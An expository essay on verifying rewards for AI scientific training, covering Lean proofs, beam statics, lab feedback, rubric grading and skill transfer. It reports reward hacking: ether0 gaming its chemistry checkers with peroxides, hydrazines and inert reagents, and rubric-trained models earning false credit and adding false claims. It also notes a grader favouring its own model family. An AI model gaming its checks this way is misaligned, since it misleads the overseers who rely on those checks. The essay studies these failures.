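> For all real numbers P, x, a, b, R₁ and R₂ with a ≠ b: if R₁ + R₂ = P and R₁ · a + R₂ · b = P · x, then R₂ = P · (x − a) / (b − a).

Here a and b are the positions of the supports, x is the position of the load, and the two assumptions are the equilibrium equations. Multiplying the first equation by a and subtracting the result from the second leaves R₂ · (b − a) = P · (x − a). Dividing by b − a, which is allowed because a ≠ b, proves the statement.

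A reward for this proof closes the trace gap because the verifier now checks the derivation. Two sign errors that cancel would fail at the first error, even if the last line was right. A lucky guess would fail because it has no argument. The statement also closes the rule gap because it covers every position of the supports. The template P · x / b has no valid proof because it is false for most values of a. Even on the symmetrical beam, where the template gives the right number, a proof would have to derive that number from the two equations.

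The guarantee holds only if the kernel is free of bugs and the checker rejects proofs that add their own assumptions or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Lean doesn't check the model's informal reasoning before the proof, although the proof's validity doesn't depend on it. The verdict is still a single bit, so a model that never completes a proof has nothing to learn from.

AI systems have recently produced machine-checked proofs of very hard results. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2, signed by its model Claude. The problem, which had been open for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself.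 Such an operator preserves addition and scaling and never stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) covers six papers dated December 4 in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result is proved in Lean. We can't tell from these program-checked proofs what rewards the model was trained on.

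A proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. If someone left "infinite-dimensional" out of the formal statement of the invariant subspace problem, a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because its only subspaces are zero and the whole space, and neither counts as nontrivial. The checker would correctly accept this proof, but the proof wouldn't resolve the intended problem. Mathematicians therefore have to read the formal statement and its definitions carefully, even if they never read the proof. This is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand.

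The same thing could happen with the beam. If the formal statement assumed that a = 0, the template would be a theorem. If its assumptions contradicted each other, such as a < b and b < a, any conclusion would have a valid proof. A model that could choose its own statements and was rewarded for proving them might drift towards such easy cases. Developers can prevent this by setting the statements in advance, but then they or another model must translate each problem correctly. Even a perfect translation takes the equilibrium equations as given, so Lean can confirm what follows from them but not that a real beam satisfies them.

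A valid proof may also explain very little. With Lean's automated algebra tools, a proof of the beam statement can be a line or two long. That proof would earn full reward without mentioning that taking moments about one support eliminates the force there, which is the idea an engineering student needs to learn. Similarly, the formal version of Claude's five-page paper establishes that the counterexample works, but a mathematician who wants to know why it works, or whether the idea could solve other problems, would start with the paper itself.

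## Which parts of scientific work have no exact checker?

The beam problems describe an ideal beam, with a pin at one end and a roller at the other. A real footbridge may rest on rubber pads or be bolted to concrete. An engineer has to decide which ideal beam it resembles before calculating any forces.

How an engineer models a bridge's supports affects the answer. Take a uniform beam of length L with a load of 13P at 0.55L. If its ends can rotate freely, the right support carries 7.15P. If clamps at both ends prevent rotation, it carries 7.47P. The clamps also add two unknown moments, so the equilibrium equations are no longer enough, and the calculation has to include how the beam bends. Hage and Buehler's checker would accept 7.15P and reject 7.47P, because whoever wrote the problem had already chosen a pin and a roller, which let the ends rotate. The checker is exact for that beam, but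 it can't determine whether the bridge's ends rotate.

### From the question to the revised hypothesis

Suppose the engineer notices that a bridge sags a little more each year. The table follows the investigation from start to finish.

| Stage | On the bridge | What a program can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is the sag worth studying? | Nothing exact |
| Idealizing the system | Do the ends rotate freely? | An approximate verdict, from measurements |
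| Stating assumptions | The steel is elastic and the supports stay level | Exactly whether a conclusion follows from them, but not whether they are true |
| Deriving a prediction | How far should the bridge sag under a given load? | An exact verdict |
| Designing a test | Where should the sensors go, and how many readings are enough? | An approximate verdict, given a model of the errors |
| Reading noisy data | Did a support sink, or did a sensor drift? | A probability, or an exact verdict in a simulation |
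| Revising the hypothesis | Which assumption should go? | Usually nothing until there are more tests |

*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar division for training data. It labels each step in a research record by its scientific role, from finding a problem to revising an idea, so that training can weight the roles differently.

Deriving a prediction suits exact verification best, and proof checkers or tests based on physical laws can cover its steps as well as its result. Choosing a question suits exact verification least. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations in place of a checker. One model learns from them to judge research ideas, and a second learns to propose follow-up ideas with high potential impact. The paper reports that the second model's ideas had more potential impact than those of the untrained models. But citations also reflect fashion and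 the size of a field, and they take years to accumulate.

Waiting longer doesn't always solve the problem. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes delayed verification, where a standard of success exists but is slow or expensive to apply, from cases where no current evaluator can judge an idea's value. A new concept may prove useful only after other researchers build on it.

Idealizations are easier to test, because they lead to different predictions. If sensors on the bridge measured 7.4P at the right support, the clamped beam would be the better model, although real ends usually rotate a little. A checker that treats one idealization as the right answer can reject sound work. You, Ke and colleagues (2026) built *FrontierPhysics*, a benchmark of 56 research projects that physicists drew from their own work. When they reviewed the tasks, one common fault they found was an unjustified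 numerical tolerance that rejected a correct physical model. On the bridge, a tolerance of 1% around 7.15P would reject the clamped beam's 7.47P, while a tolerance of 5% would accept both models and so wouldn't distinguish them.

The quality of a test is often a matter of degree. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a binary criterion is insufficient for open-ended research because it can't distinguish between correct solutions of different quality. For particle physics, the paper converts measures such as discovery significance (how unlikely the data would be if there were no new signal) into a reward between 0 and 1. A program can compute this reward exactly, but the result depends on which model of the ordinary background events physicists choose.

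With noisy data, even a perfect analysis sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a statistical test wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, and misses 20% of real effects. If half the effects tested are real, a researcher who runs the test correctly will still reach the wrong conclusion 12.5% of the time.

A simulation can provide the true answer because its developers set that answer. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a model works in simulated laboratories. It receives a claimed treatment effect, the smallest difference that matters, a data table with a quality-control log, and a budget for new experiments. It can run statistical tests and spend some of the budget on a replication before it commits to a decision. A program then checks the decision.

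If a developer rewards only true conclusions and all the rollouts in a group analyze the same misleading data, the sound analyses get 0 and a careless one that happens to reach the truth gets 1. The developer could instead reward the best decision given the data, but would then have to specify what counts as good statistical practice.

### Molecules that passed the checks

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organization FutureHouse. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 640,730 chemistry problems, most of them with a binary reward. The checkers differed by task, and each tested only part of what the task was meant to achieve.

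| Task | What earns the reward | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | The atoms add up and the structure looks plausible | Whether the molecule is of any use |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A trained model predicts the required change | The solubility that a laboratory would measure |
| Find a reaction that makes a target molecule | All ingredients are for sale, and a trained model predicts the target as the product | Whether the reaction works in a flask |
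| Identify a molecule from an organism | The structure is at least 70% similar to the true one | Whether it is exactly the right molecule |
| Predict scent, safety or other measured properties | The chosen option matches the experiment | Whether the model could propose a new molecule |

The trained models used on solubility and reactions are not symbolic verifiers, so an exact program can end up testing an approximate prediction.

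The researchers needed several attempts at the plausibility check because the policy found ways around hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-likeness. It added peroxides, which contain two bonded oxygen atoms, to reach the required number of oxygens. It also added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogen atoms, to raise the predicted solubility. Peroxides are often unstable and hydrazines are often toxic, so a chemist would rarely want either in a drug.

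To screen the molecules their model proposed, Narayanan and colleagues broke known molecules into rings and small groups of atoms, stored the pieces, and rejected any proposal with a piece that wasn't in the store. This stopped the worst proposals, but the model still used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry though undesirable in drugs. The researchers removed answers with such unwanted groups from the examples they used between training stages. In the last 50 steps of reinforcement learning, they also gave a bonus to correct answers without them.

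The search for purchasable ingredients also had loopholes, which Andrew White, one of ether0's developers, described on the podcast Latent Space. The model added nitrogen gas, which is for sale but takes no part in the reaction. It then used acid-base chemistry to move a single atom, which leaves almost all the work of making the molecule undone. White's team eventually built what he called a "ridiculous catalog" of purchasable compounds to check against.

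A checker that accepts only familiar pieces would reject a molecule with a new kind of group, even if it were a real discovery. White also recalled that a paper in *Nature* that year had shown that compounds of six nitrogen atoms can exist under extreme conditions.

With this reward, ether0 still learned a lot of chemistry. It beat the leading general models of the time and four human experts on every task with open answers. It predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after 46,000 examples, while a specialized model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions reached 64.1%.

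The model's written reasoning got worse as its accuracy improved, with invented chemicals, stray foreign characters and thoughts unrelated to the problem. When the researchers filtered Arabic characters out of the examples, it started using Cyrillic ones. Filtering out the bad reasoning before the final stage also raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

### When the verdict comes from a laboratory

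An experiment can catch what a prediction misses, but it is a poor source of frequent rewards. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources. In biomedicine, feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, and each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

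Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero required more than five million verdicts. If each verdict came from a one-week experiment, a laboratory running 1,000 experiments at a time would need about a century to produce them.

A result may also leave it unclear what went wrong. If a drug fails to shrink tumors in mice, the researchers may have targeted the wrong protein, the dose may have been too low, or the drug may never have reached the tumor. Each explanation calls for a different revision. This is credit assignment again, but here researchers can't sample another thousand rollouts. A well-chosen second experiment, such as measuring how much of the drug is in the tumor, could help more than many repeats of the first.

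*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found only nine systems that go from hypothesis to test to revised hypothesis without handing the work back to a person. In seven, the test is a program or another mechanical check. In another, the only evidence for a complete cycle is the developers' own claim. The ninth, CAMEO, searched for better materials and was validated by physical experiments. It dates from 2020, before large language models were used for such work. Zitnik and colleagues note that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists. But a laboratory can confirm a finding without the result becoming feedback for the system that proposed it.

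### Grading against a list of criteria

Where no program can give a verdict and experiments are too slow, developers usually turn to a rubric. This is a written list of criteria with weights, and a language model decides whether an output meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

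A rubric for explaining the sagging bridge might give 5 points for a cause that fits the measurements, 3 for a way to test it, and 2 for avoiding false statements. An answer that gives such a cause and makes no false statements, but proposes no test, gets 7/10, or 0.7.

Rubrics make it possible to grade work that has no single right answer. In *FrontierPhysics*, a model has to review the literature, plan and carry out a project, and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and a second model grades the paper and the work behind it. Some of the rubric's criteria are essential, and failing any of these, or the numerical check, makes the score zero. The other criteria earn 0, 1 or 2 points each, weighted by importance. You et al. point out that a paper can pass every numerical check and still be poorly motivated or badly argued.

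A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, also regraded some of the work. The two graders almost always agreed on whether GPT-6 Astra's projects passed, but Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards projects by other Claude models.

Using a rubric as a reward puts more pressure on it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the grader's credit on newly credited criteria was rejected by all three panel models.

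| Grader in training | Credit the panel rejected, medicine | Credit the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The graders wrongly gave credit in a few recurring ways. They sometimes accepted one thing when a criterion asked for two, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. Both graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

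Both models improved on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving and finished at 0.316.

But HealthBench is itself a rubric, and a rubric can reward the wrong things even if the grader applies it perfectly. The researchers asked the panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

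The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a layout feature, while less than 9% went to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the panel consisted of models instead of doctors or scientists, but the panel's reversal is hard to explain as a grading error because the same three models made both comparisons.

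*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that training reward and an independent measure of quality diverged. It suggests leaving out a random subset of criteria each time, with the same subset left out for every rollout on a question. A fixed trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then raises the reward less reliably. This reduces reward hacking, but it can't add criteria that were missing from the rubric.

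### Do checkable skills carry over?

The case for relying on exact rewards is that much scientific work requires the same skills as checkable problems. A model that learns to split a problem into parts, test its own result and abandon a failing approach could use those skills on a question with no stored answer.

Skills transfer between checkable tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic puzzles improved its results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) cites several studies in which better reasoning also helped on tasks that don't seem to need reasoning. Its method turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the choice, but recognizing the best of several answers is easier than writing one.

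*Where and What to Reward?* gives more direct evidence. It trained copies of one model with the same update rule and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation by having a language model compare answers with those of a reference model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
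| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone, with a reward that checked only final answers, produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain from training on conversation and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. This transfer is substantial, but it levels off. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, hardly better than the model trained on mathematics. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, since the model trained on conversation almost matched the verifier-trained model on MATH-500 without seeing a stored answer.

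Narrow training can also damage other abilities. Narayanan and colleagues report that intensive reinforcement learning on chemistry removed ether0's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that learned to reproduce figures from machine learning papers without seeing the originals, using another company's coding agent as a tool. It reproduced figures more faithfully than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in fields outside its training, such as materials science and weather forecasting. In every case, though, the original researchers had already chosen the question and found a result worth plotting.

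BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) is closer to a full test. BenchFlow trained GLM-5.3-Flash, an open 320-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The training used only physics, but the evaluations also covered other sciences and programming.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (research projects) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
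| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks in many sciences) | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 89.5% | 89.8% |

Programs grade Terminal-Bench-Science, so its result shows transfer between checkable tasks. BenchFlow also ran the original model on these tasks in the same setup, and five of the six tasks that only the trained model solved were outside physics. FrontierPhysics also requires an acceptable paper, so it is better evidence about work that a program can't fully check, but 7.1% is only four of 56 projects.

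Some of the gains may not come from training. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the original model's published score comes from runs with different software and an 8-hour limit, while the trained model had 24 hours. BenchFlow also helped create FrontierPhysics, although it finished writing the original training tasks before that benchmark came out.

A model can do well on checkable questions and still fail at research. In BenchFlow's comparison of published models, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.3% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly but completed none of the FrontierPhysics projects. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on those projects, completed a third. The projects are much longer than the questions, so endurance and skill with software explain some of the gap. But when You and colleagues had physicists read GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts, they found that its main weaknesses were a lack of rigor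 and expert intuition, more than gaps in physics knowledge or errors in execution.
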